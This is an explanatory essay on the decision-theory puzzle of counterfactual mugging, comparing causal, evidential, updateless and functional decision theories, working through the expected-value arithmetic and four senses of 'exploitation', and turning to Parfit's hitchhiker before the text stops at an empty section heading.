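# Counterfactual mugging: is an agent that pays the mugger being exploited?

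## The problem and the terms needed to judge it

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A stranger asks the agent for money after a coin toss. Paying brings the agent nothing. But if the coin had landed the other way, the stranger would have rewarded an agent willing to pay. Some decision theorists think this is reason enough to pay. Others reply that an agent that pays gives its money away to anyone who rewards being exploitable. Part of the disagreement is over the word "exploited", which people use for several kinds of loss.

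### Nesov's version

The usual form of the problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a short post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts what an agent would do in situations the agent may never face, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega had decided that on tails it would ask the agent for $100. On heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Paying or refusing will change nothing else in the world. Nesov took Omega from Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where it is a superintelligence from another galaxy.

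The two ways the coin could have landed are called *branches*. The mugger asks for payment in the tails branch and gives any reward in the heads branch. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to the branches before it learns how the coin landed, here one half each. A *policy* specifies what the agent does after each possible observation. A *payer* is an agent whose policy is to pay when asked on tails, and a *refuser* is one whose policy is not to pay.

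Nesov added several stipulations, each of which removes an easy reason for paying or refusing. The agent knows that Omega is honest, so it cannot refuse on the ground that the $10,000 was never on offer. The deal is unique and Omega will not come back, so the agent cannot treat the $100 as an investment in later rounds. Paying would look much less strange in a repeated game, as one reader remarked under the post. The agent also hears of the game only after the coin has landed, when it is too late to bind itself. With warning, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, which would have made paying $100 on tails the cheaper option.

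Nesov's last stipulation is that the coin is deterministic, so it lands the same way in practically all worlds and almost nobody receives the reward. This removes a reason to pay that depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world. If the toss were a quantum event, half of the agent's counterparts would collect $10,000, and an agent that cared about them might pay for their sake.

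The idea predates Nesov's post. A commenter there pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who each day meets either a beggar or a god. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar met in the god's place. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions to maximise expected utility at the time of planning, and then to stick to the plan, so the traveller gives the penny. His case is easier to accept than Nesov's because the meetings recur. Von Korff observed that if people got their food only in this way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread quickly. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* came out in 2006, had also defended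 paying in a similar but more complicated case, where the agent has to work out for itself how the random event turned out.

### What the main theories do when asked

Four decision theories matter here, and Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the easiest way to tell them apart. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past predictions were 99% correct has already filled the boxes and left. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

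Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls it the modern academic standard and describes its procedure in terms of a causal graph. The agent cuts the links between the act and its causes, sets the act by hand, and sees what follows from it. The choice does not affect what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever is inside, and the causal decision theorist takes both. When Omega asks for $100, the only effect of paying is losing $100, so this agent refuses.

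Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because learning that it had done so would make the box 99% likely to be full. It wins $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for agents that take both boxes. But the same agent also refuses to pay Omega, because it already knows that the coin landed tails. Learning that it is the kind of agent that pays would have been good news an hour earlier, but it can no longer raise the chance of a reward that the agent knows it has missed.

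Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as a piece of code that receives an input (everything it remembers and perceives) and returns an output, and the world as a larger program that calls this code. The agent picks the output that gives the best overall result when the larger program runs. Dai writes the mugging as a program with one run for each face of the coin. In one run, Omega asks for the money. In the other, Omega works out what the code would return if asked, and pays accordingly. When the agent hears that the coin landed tails, it learns which input it has received, but it still considers the heads run because its output affects what happens there. It therefore pays. It also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

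Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe UDT more compactly in *Embedded Agency* as doing whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed to doing. They add that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee all the possible situations. Nesov's agent had never heard of Omega's game, so the relevant prior has to be the one it would have held if it had considered the game before the toss.

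Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given that other things in the world may compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators, which must agree about 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of the agent's function, so the agent takes one box. Omega also has such a model, so if the function returns "pay" for the input "asked on tails", the agent receives $10,000 when the coin lands heads.

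That last step works only if the agent still counts the heads branch after learning that the coin landed tails. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make this explicit. Write U for utility, D for the act, D* for the rule that produces the act, O for what the agent has observed, and "do" for setting something by hand in the graph. The quantities that the theories maximise are then:

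- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(D* = d*)]

The observation appears in the first two lines but not the third. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateful* if it takes in the observation before picking an act, and *updateless* if it picks a rule without first taking in the observation. They treat this as separate from the question about causes and evidence, and also describe updateless versions of CDT and EDT. Their formula simplifies FDT slightly by having the agent choose the whole rule, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have it choose only the output for its present observation.

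The distinction that matters for the mugging is between updateful and updateless theories. Standard CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, but both refuse to pay Omega because they update on the coin having landed tails. UDT and FDT agents pay. Here, a *policy-level* decision theory is any theory that picks the policy with the highest expected value under the prior and then follows it. UDT is the main example, and writers on the mugging use FDT in the same way.

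These questions are still unsettled. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% took both of Newcomb's boxes and 31.2% took one, and new analyses of the problem are still appearing. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent able to commit to paying before Omega's toss should do so. They disagree about whether an agent that never had that chance should pay.

### What paying is worth by the prior

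Before the toss, the payer has an even chance of gaining $10,000 and an even chance of losing $100. Nesov's calculation is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

The refuser gets nothing in either branch, so its policy is worth $0. (Dollars stand in for utility here: the agent cares equally about each one.)

Omega does not have to be perfect for this to hold. Let p be the chance of heads, R the reward, C the cost of paying, and a the probability that Omega predicts correctly, whichever sort of agent it faces. On heads, a payer collects R with probability a. A refuser collects R with probability 1 − a, when Omega mistakes it for a payer. The two policies are then worth

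payer: paR − (1 − p)C

refuser: p(1 − a)R

and paying is the better policy when the first exceeds the second, that is, when

p(2a − 1)R > (1 − p)C.

With Nesov's figures this becomes 5,000 × (2a − 1) > 50, so a must exceed 50.5%. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance because the reward is a hundred times the cost. At 90% accuracy, the payer's policy has an expected value of $4,450 and the refuser's $500. At 50%, the prediction carries no information, and the payer's expected value is $50 lower than the refuser's.

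Whether the policy of paying is profitable on average depends on the gap between a payer's chance of the reward and a refuser's, not on the predictor's overall accuracy. Suppose that nine people in ten are refusers and a predictor writes down "refuses" for everybody. It is right 90% of the time, but no payer ever gets a reward, so the policy of paying loses $50 on average. At Nesov's stakes, the gap must be larger than one percentage point. If the predictor has the same accuracy, a, for payers and refusers, the gap is 2a − 1. Dai gives the same condition in words, saying that the agent pays if choosing to pay makes it more likely, by a large enough margin, that Omega predicts payment.

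*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises a related doubt about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor only sorts people into categories and relies on how earlier participants behaved, it is unclear whether an FDT agent should take one box, because the prediction doesn't model that agent's own reasoning. FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's reasoning. Nesov's Omega is closer to this kind of predictor, since it works out what this particular agent would do if asked to pay.

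### Why choosing by policy usually changes nothing

An agent that still uses its prior after seeing how the coin landed seems to ignore evidence. If it did, any bookmaker could easily take its money, even without Omega.

If a bookmaker shows the agent a coin that has landed tails and offers an even bet of $100 on heads, an agent that pays the mugger will decline. A naive reading of "uses the prior" has the agent regard the bet as fair because it still gives heads a probability of one half, but this overlooks that the agent is choosing a policy. The policy "accept when offered the bet after tails" loses $100 in the tails branch and earns nothing in the heads branch, where the bookmaker never makes the offer. By the prior, it is worth 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50. Promising a million dollars on heads would not change the agent's decision, because it could win only in a branch where the bookmaker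 never offers the bet.

| Choice after tails | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse Omega | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept the bookmaker's bet | $0 | −$100 | −$50 |
| Decline the bookmaker's bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two cases differ only in the heads column. Unlike the bookmaker, Omega decides what to pay on heads by looking at what the agent would do on tails.

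The general result takes one line of algebra. Suppose that in each possible world w the payoff u depends only on w and on the act the agent actually performs there. Group the worlds by what the agent observes in them. The value of a policy by the prior is then

V = Σₒ P(o) × [ Σ_w P(w | o) × u(w, act after o) ].

Each bracket contains only one entry of the policy, the act that follows observation o, so the agent can maximise the brackets one at a time. Maximising a bracket means updating on o and then picking the act with the highest expected payoff, which is what an updateful agent does. The factor P(o) only scales the bracket and cannot change which act is best. So whenever no branch's payoff depends on what the agent would do in another branch, updating and then maximising gives the policy with the highest expected payoff under the prior.

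Dai makes the same point with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent states a probability that it will be red. A logarithmic rule scores the answers, so the agent does best by being well calibrated. Dai's agent never updates explicitly. It looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all possible orders of the draws. That function is the ordinary one, the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. It gives 5/10 at the start, 4/9 if the first ball was red, and 3/8 if the second was red as well.

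In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on heads depends on the act the agent's policy prescribes on tails. The policy's expected value therefore can't be maximized one branch at a time, and the best policy can include an act that looks bad when its branch is considered alone. Agents that pay and agents that refuse behave alike when betting with a bookmaker, when betting on draws from an urn, and in most of ordinary life. They differ when someone's treatment of the agent in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

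### Four tests of exploitation

When we call an agent exploited, we are comparing its policy with something else, most naturally another policy it could have had. In counterfactual mugging, that other policy is refusing to pay. The two policies can still be compared in at least four ways, and a policy may do well on one comparison and badly on another.

The most severe is a *sure loss*, in which the agent ends up worse off in every branch. Someone who gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. A money pump also produces a sure loss, through a series of trades that returns the agent to where it started, minus the fees.

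An agent can also have an *expected loss by the prior*, which means that its policy loses on average, measured before it observes anything. A gambler who bets a dollar on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red, loses about five cents a spin on average. He may well go home richer, so an expected loss need not be a sure loss. A sure loss is always an expected loss, however, because a policy that does worse in every branch does worse on any weighting of the branches.

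An agent takes a *known loss* when, given what it knows after the observation, its act is certain to leave it worse off. For example, a woman takes a known loss if she loses a bet to a stranger she will never meet again and pays him although he could not make her. The bet may have been an excellent one when she made it, and perhaps he would not have accepted it from someone who looked likely to walk away. The test applies to a single act in a single branch, so a policy can include known losses and still be the best one available, judged by the prior.

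The last test is whether there is a *profiting opponent*, another party who gains on average because the agent has the policy it has. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a blackmailer who threatens a stock-trading program only once he is confident that it will pay, so the program is threatened because it is willing to pay. Taken alone, this is the weakest of the four tests. A baker profits from his customers' policy of buying bread, and nobody thinks he exploits them, because they gain too. A profiting opponent counts against a policy only if the agent would have done better, on average, with a different one.

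## The single mugging: the case for paying and the case against

Payers and refusers accept the same numbers but disagree about whether to judge the policy of paying, which is worth $4,950 in expectation before the toss, or the act of paying, which costs $100 after tails. Nesov ended *Counterfactual Mugging* by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning, and most later arguments are attempts to answer his question.

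### The value of the policy

The simplest argument for paying runs as follows.

1. By the prior, the policy of paying has a higher expected value than the policy of refusing.
2. An agent should carry out the policy with the highest expected value by its prior.
3. So the agent should pay when Omega asks.

Premise 1 is arithmetic, so the dispute is about premise 2. Soares and Fallenstein defend it by arguing that finding the best policy for a scenario and then acting on it captures "the best available action" better than comparing acts alone. They point out that in their test case, a blackmail problem, a causal decision theorist who had to choose what kind of agent to send in would also choose by policy. CDT recommends something different only once the agent has observed the blackmail.

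The $4,950 already includes the heads branch at half weight, and someone who knows that the coin landed tails can ask why that branch should count at all. Answering that counting it gives better results on average is circular, because the average is better only if heads counts. The refuser's calculation has a similar defect. It gives heads no weight because the agent has updated, but whether to update before choosing is what is in dispute. Neither calculation will persuade anyone who doesn't already accept its weighting of the branches, so the payer needs some further reason to use the weights from before the toss.

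An agent that can't decide between the two views might still pay as a hedge. Let q be its confidence that the policy view is right. If that view is right, paying is better by $4,950, and if it is wrong, paying is worse by $100. Paying is then the better gamble when

q × $4,950 > (1 − q) × $100,

which holds for any q above about 1.98%. A one-in-fifty doubt about refusing is just enough. This may be sensible advice for a person who actually meets Omega, but it treats dollars counted by one theory as interchangeable with dollars counted by its rival, and it's not obvious that they are. It also leaves open which theory is correct.

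### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Nesov's agent had no chance to sign a contract before the toss. Many defenders of paying think that this makes no difference.

1. Given warning and the means, the agent would have bound itself to pay.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without having bound oneself.
3. So the agent should pay.

Almost everyone accepts premise 1. Yudkowsky and Soares assert premise 2 in nearly these words, and add that agents who predictably act this way tend to get rich. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate premise 2 with the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. If an agent sees the million, realises that it would have liked to bind itself to leaving the $1,000, and leaves it, it gets exactly what a bound agent would get.

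Paying the mugger is harder to accept than taking one box in the transparent Newcomb problem. In both cases the agent's act loses money given what it can see, and a policy-level theory treats the cases alike. But the agent who sees two full boxes gives up $1,000 and leaves with a million, so it can see what its policy gained, while the agent facing Omega gives up $100 and leaves with nothing. Anyone who accepts one-boxing because the agent leaves rich may reasonably hesitate to accept paying the mugger.

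Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a careful academic defence of something close to premise 2, although he doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging. He starts from a 2004 puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece gives Eve utility equal to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve does better by accepting at each offer. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with a utility of −9. The three philosophers blamed Eve's situation, not her reasoning. She would have bound herself to stop at some point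 if she could have.

Meacham calls the principle behind this excuse the Binding Principle: a bad result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves is no mark against a decision theory. He rejects it, because a case in which Eve can bind herself is a different case with more options in it, and good advice there doesn't make up for bad advice here. The excuse would be fair if no theory could keep an unbound Eve out of trouble. But Meacham describes one that can, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, and it scores each complete strategy S by

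CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) × iu(w).

Here w ranges over possible worlds, iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S. The agent then performs the act the best strategy prescribes for its present situation.

In Omega's game, the evidential version of this theory recommends paying, since initial credences of one half give the strategy of paying an expected value of $4,950. The causal version recommends paying only if following the strategy affects Omega's prediction, which it could not do if Omega made the prediction before the agent was born. The result also depends on what "initial" means. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the credences that the agent happened to start life with, and prefers those it ought to have with no evidence. On that reading, the theory still works under Nesov's stipulation that the agent hears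 of the game too late, because an agent with no evidence gives heads a probability of one half however long ago the coin landed.

Edward McClennen's older theory of resolute choice doesn't cover Nesov's case, because it applies to agents who have made a plan, and Nesov's agent never made one. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it, even if a later self would prefer something else. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) contrasts this with sophisticated choice, which treats a person's successive selves as players in a game and looks for a plan that each will want to carry out when its turn comes. Resolute choice might work better than cooperation between strangers, since successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. Meacham's theory, unlike McClennen's, requires neither an earlier plan nor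 strength of will.

Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, and that we should judge a theory by whether its verdicts are intuitively correct. That test doesn't clearly favour paying, since Nesov himself wrote that handing over the money seems absurd from the agent's current position. Meacham also concedes that his theory has odd results. It implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar where she expects to start drinking, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

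Yudkowsky and Soares also use the value of information to argue that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act. Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects free information to make it worse off. An EDT agent violates this assumption in the transparent Newcomb problem, where it would pay for a blindfold. Similarly, if Omega asked for a sealed instruction to pay if tails before showing anyone the coin, an EDT agent would sign it and expect to gain $4,950. If it saw tails first, it would refuse. A refuser can answer that the usual assumption fails when someone rewards or punishes the agent for how it would use the information, as Omega does.

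### Rewriting oneself

Some agents may be able to change their own decision procedure, and this gives rise to an argument that updateful theories undermine themselves.

1. An updateful agent that thinks about future muggings expects to do better if it becomes a payer.
2. If the change is cheap, the agent's own theory therefore tells it to become one.
3. A theory that tells its followers to abandon it is not the right theory of rational choice.
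4. So updateful theories are wrong to recommend refusing.

Premises 1 and 2 are fairly safe. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a forum post from 2023, calls this kind of reasoning a "meta-commitment" and accepts that committing now raises the expected payoff from future muggings. A CDT agent would expect the change to help only where Omega bases its prediction on the rewritten agent, since nothing the agent does now can affect an earlier prediction.

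Premise 3 is less secure. Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending when it ranks the behaviour of its own followers among the best strategies available, and he gives examples where a rule is not at fault for lacking this property. An agent who expects to forget some fact, for instance, may prefer a crude rule to a good rule applied with faulty credences. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update properly, keep the same values and stick to their rule. Even for these agents, neither CDT nor EDT is always self-recommending. Meacham treats this as a reason to look for a better rule, though one that other considerations could outweigh.

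The more serious difficulty is that the argument doesn't cover the case Nesov described. An agent that rewrites itself at noon has no reason to commit to paying on a coin that it already knows landed tails. By its own standards, it does best by becoming an agent that pays in every later mugging but refuses in this one. Builders who knew the result and cared only about the actual outcome would likewise give their agent a prior on which the coin landed tails, and even a UDT agent with that prior refuses to pay.

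A defender can reply that hardly anyone faces a decision without any relevant history. A woman who has read about the mugging but never met Omega is choosing now, before any toss, how to think about such cases. If she concludes that she should pay, she has no obvious reason to think differently when Omega appears. An agent's refusals before it works this out look like the early mistakes of any learner. This reply seems right about people who have considered the problem in advance, but Nesov's agent has not done so.

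### Lost bets

A commenter under Nesov's post tried to make paying seem ordinary with an analogy. A prize company sells 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Weeks later, when the company's van reaches your house, 98 tickets have been sold and none has won, so one of the last two must be the winner. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. He picks the losing ticket and asks you for his $100 back. If you owe Bob the money, and Omega's request is the same in every way that matters, then you should pay Omega.

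Another reader agreed that you should pay Bob, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Bob's purchase had an expected profit of $4,900, close to the $4,950 from Omega's offer in Nesov's problem. It is $50 lower because you would have repaid Bob for a winning ticket as well.

Readers soon found differences between this story and Nesov's problem. You will go on living next to Bob, and you'd like him to do the same again. Omega's reward depends on your being the sort of person who pays on tails, but the story doesn't make clear that Bob would have kept a winning ticket from you if you were the sort who doesn't repay losing ones. Bob is also $100 out of pocket because he tried to do you a favour, while on tails Omega has spent nothing. If Bob were emigrating the next morning, many people would still want to repay him, but they would do so out of fairness, and Nesov's problem asks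 what an agent should do if it cares only about the money. An ordinary lost bet differs further because the loser agreed to it. Still, the story shows that people willingly pay for gambles that have already failed, and don't feel robbed.

### The coin has already landed

The refuser's main argument is short.

1. The agent knows that the coin landed tails.
2. Given tails, paying leaves it $100 poorer, and nothing it does can bring it the $10,000.
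3. An agent that cares only about money should not choose an act that it knows will leave it with less.
4. So the agent should refuse.

Nesov stipulates the first two premises, so the dispute is over the third. The philosopher William MacAskill defends a similar general principle for choices whose payoffs are certain. Payers reject the premise, but they haven't overlooked the $100, since their calculation includes it.

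Both sides appeal to the slogan that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky used it to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and urged readers not to cling to any particular "ritual of cognition". Nesov borrowed that phrase when he wrote that only such a ritual stands between Omega and the agent's $100. A refuser can reply that an agent who cares about winning should keep the money. Refusers finish richer among the agents Omega asks to pay, but payers finish richer on average among all those for whom Omega tosses a coin. Either result could be called winning, so the slogan doesn't settle whether to pay.

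Some people deny premise 1, but their objection changes the problem. They suppose that Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation of the agent, so an agent that hears the request might be the simulation. In that case the coin really landed heads, and the simulated agent's answer determines whether the real agent gets $10,000. If the agent is equally likely to be either one, paying has an expected value of $4,950 even after it takes Omega's request into account, provided that a simulated agent cares about the real one's money. However, Nesov says only that Omega can work out what the agent would do, and an honest Omega could hardly tell a simulation that the coin had landed tails when it hadn't. An agent that is certain of tails can't raise this objection.

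### A good disposition and a rational act

A refuser can grant that it is good to be a payer but argue that this is no reason to hand over the $100 now, because a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it produces are irrational. A shopkeeper's reputation for losing his temper may protect him from thieves, but it would still be foolish of him to chase an armed one down an alley.

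One commenter replied to Nesov's doubters that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, "then when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". Another wondered how much of this depends on human habit and how much is a matter of definition. Part of it is certainly true by definition, because if Omega never errs, no agent can have the disposition to pay and then keep the money. But an agent that refuses learns only that it was never a payer, and once the coin has landed tails, it loses nothing by learning this. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, by contrast, an agent that takes one box learns that it has probably been disposed to do so all along and that the million is waiting.

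Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, helps locate the disagreement by comparing a decision theorist to a pharmacist running a trial, who has to decide what to vary between subjects. If the experimenter varies the act in Newcomb's problem and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision theory the subjects follow, theories that recommend taking one box do far better. Greene favours the second kind of trial and groups Meacham and McClennen with David Gauthier, who holds that a disposition is rational if no alternative has higher expected utility.

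In the mugging, comparing subjects who follow different theories isn't enough, because the result also depends on when the trial begins. Greene wants the trial to reproduce what the agent knows, with the agent's errors removed. An agent that Omega has asked for money knows that the coin landed tails, so a trial that reproduces its knowledge contains only tails, and subjects who follow a paying theory finish $100 behind. They come out ahead, by $4,950 on average, only if the trial begins before the toss. The transparent Newcomb problem doesn't have this complication, because a subject's theory affects whether it sees a full box, whereas nothing about the subject affects Omega's coin. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* raises a related worry about theories that assess dispositions or rules. If the coin is deterministic, heads was never going to happen,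 and an assessment made after learning of tails will leave heads out.

Schmied suggests keeping the commitment to pay but giving up the claim that paying is rational. Everyone should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People who do so will act as FDT advises, and they can still call paying irrational if they like. Wei Dai objected in the comments on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that this concedes too much. He would rather look for an account of rationality on which agents always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with choices and one with commitments, and he says that the framing is not his preferred view.

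This disagreement has little practical effect on agents who committed to paying before they met Omega, because they pay on either account. It matters for an agent that never committed, which should pay if paying is simply the rational act. But if paying is only what a sensible commitment would have required, that agent needs a reason to adopt the commitment after the coin lands tails, when the only immediate result will be losing $100.

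### Selves that do not exist

Nesov's coin is deterministic, so the person who would have received $10,000 does not exist, which gives refusers another argument. Decision theory usually takes an agent's aims as given, and an agent that cares only about what actually happens to it makes no logical mistake. So the refuser sees no reason to spend real money for someone imaginary.

This is a good reply only to payers who appeal to sympathy for a counterfactual twin, and most don't. A completely selfish agent that heard of the game before the toss would want to be a payer, because as far as it knew, it might receive the $10,000 itself. The payer gives the branches the same weights after the toss as that agent gave them before it, which requires no sympathy for anyone.

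Still, the objection exposes UDT's assumption that an agent's values can be applied to whole histories of the world from a standpoint outside them. People seem to have values that refer to themselves and the present, such as wanting *this* person, here, to have enough to eat. After the coin lands tails, "this person" will never see the reward. Before learning the result, an agent with such values can want its tails self to pay, but once it learns that it *is* the tails self, it can want to keep the money.

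Payers find it unstable to endorse paying before the coin toss and then refuse afterwards. It would be strange for a traveller to plan to take the ferry if the bridge is closed, find it closed, and then refuse to board, having learned nothing else and with no change of taste. The refuser's behaviour looks similar if its preferences over complete outcomes have stayed the same. If its preferences refer to "me, now", they have changed, and the comparison with the traveller fails. Whether a rational agent may have such preferences is a question about values that the mugging doesn't settle.

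### Whose viewpoint counts

The arguments from binding and from self-rewriting both show that an updateful agent disagrees with its earlier self, but not which of the two it should follow. A payer who says "you would have wanted to pay" assumes that the earlier viewpoint has authority over the later one, which the refuser denies. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* acknowledges that acting updatelessly means doing something that is, to a first approximation, bad by the agent's current judgment. Anyone who isn't already updateless therefore needs a reason to act that way that doesn't presuppose the conclusion.

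In ordinary life people usually favor the later viewpoint because it is better informed. But an agent that learns the coin landed tails doesn't discover a flaw in the plan to pay, because the plan was made for that outcome. This is probably the best argument for the earlier viewpoint, and it distinguishes the mugging from cases where people rightly abandon a plan because something unforeseen has happened. The refuser can accept all of this and answer that the news still matters, since the agent now knows which outcome it has to live with.

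Some defenders of paying add that we think about decisions in advance to guide later choices, so decision theory should take the view from before the toss. This argument nearly assumes its conclusion, because one can also ask what to do once the offer has been made. The case for refusing has a similar weakness. If we judge each theory by its own standard at the moment of choice, updateful theories will support refusing and updateless theories will support paying, which doesn't help us choose between them.

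Raising the stakes makes the earlier viewpoint harder to follow. Suppose that on tails Omega asks for your hand, and on heads it would have saved your life. Many people who would pay $100 would hesitate, although the policy is still excellent for anyone who values life far more than a hand. Commenters on Nesov's post raised the demand as far as murdering fifteen people, and one replied that an agent facing such a request is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. These examples don't refute the policy view, but they suggest that people are willing to pay partly because $100 matters little to them.

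An agent that considered such games beforehand or expects to meet more of them therefore has a strong case for paying. But an agent does not have to accept any of these arguments for paying if it first hears of the game after the coin lands tails, will never play again and cares only about its own branch.

### What each party gains and loses

An agent can make a doubtful choice without being exploited. The payoffs below use Nesov's figures and assume that Omega never errs.

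| Party | Heads | Tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuser | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Omega, facing a payer | −$10,000 | +$100 | −$4,950 |
| Omega, facing a refuser | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The payer does not suffer a sure loss, because it is $10,000 better off on heads. It also has no expected loss by the prior, since its policy gains $4,950 on average. But it does take a known loss, because it knows when it hands over the $100 that it will get nothing back. A committed UDT agent might say it has lost dollars but no utility, because it values the whole policy and would choose it again. The test here measures loss in dollars, though, and the payer is $100 worse off than if it had refused.

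No opponent profits from the agent either. If Omega played once with each of 1,000 payers, it would expect to collect $50,000 from those who got tails and hand out $5,000,000 to those who got heads, a loss of $4,950 per payer. This result depends on Omega's honesty about the toss. Someone who knew in advance how each deterministic coin would land, and approached payers only with coins that would land tails, would make $100 every time.

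## Parfit's hitchhiker, a card game and a two-sided mugging

Nesov's payer looks exploited because it hands over $100 knowing that it will get nothing back. It is harder to say that agents with similar policies are exploited in three other problems. A traveller pays for his rescue after it is over, a card player doesn't reveal a harmless card, and an agent pays Omega whichever way the coin lands.

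### Stranded in the desert

The traveller comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver there is a stranger. The man offers him a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival because he can't pay now. He can't lie convincingly, because his blush or tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert all night.

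Deciding to keep his promise would get the man home, but Parfit argues that he can't decide to do something he knows he will not do. If he could sincerely decide to keep it, he would already have stopped being never self-denying. He needs a different disposition, that of a trustworthy person who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

Parfit used the case to test the Self-interest Theory, which holds that the supremely rational aim for each person is that his own life go as well as possible. He concluded that the case doesn't refute the theory, because under it the man should become trustworthy if he can, so following the theory isn't what leaves him stranded. But the theory also implies that the trustworthy man acts irrationally when he gets home and pays. Parfit thought a believer in the theory could accept both claims, and called such cases "rational irrationality".

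Parfit supports this with a story about an armed robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats have no effect on him. It is rational for him to take the drug and to stay drugged while the robber is in the house, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. So it can be rational to acquire a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, even if it is not rational to act on it. Parfit makes the same point with a man who has trained himself to ignore threats.

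He also argues more generally that the Self-interest Theory's advice to believe that paying is rational doesn't show that it is, though he allows that there may be other grounds for thinking so. Suppose the theory implies that people should make themselves believe that keeping costly promises is rational. If the theory is true, that belief is false, because the theory also implies that keeping such promises is irrational, and if the theory is false, its advice can't support the belief. The same reasoning weakens the argument that updateful theories refute themselves by implying that their followers should become payers.

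However, the robbery differs from the desert case in an important way. The drugged man's ravings are by-products of a condition that protects him, and he would be just as well protected if he could calmly refuse to open the safe whatever the robber did. In the desert, the driver is trying to predict whether the traveller will actually pay, so a disposition to pay that never led to payment would not help the traveller if the driver could see through it. Someone who favours choosing by policy can therefore agree that the drugged man acts irrationally and deny that the traveller does.

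### A driver who reads faces

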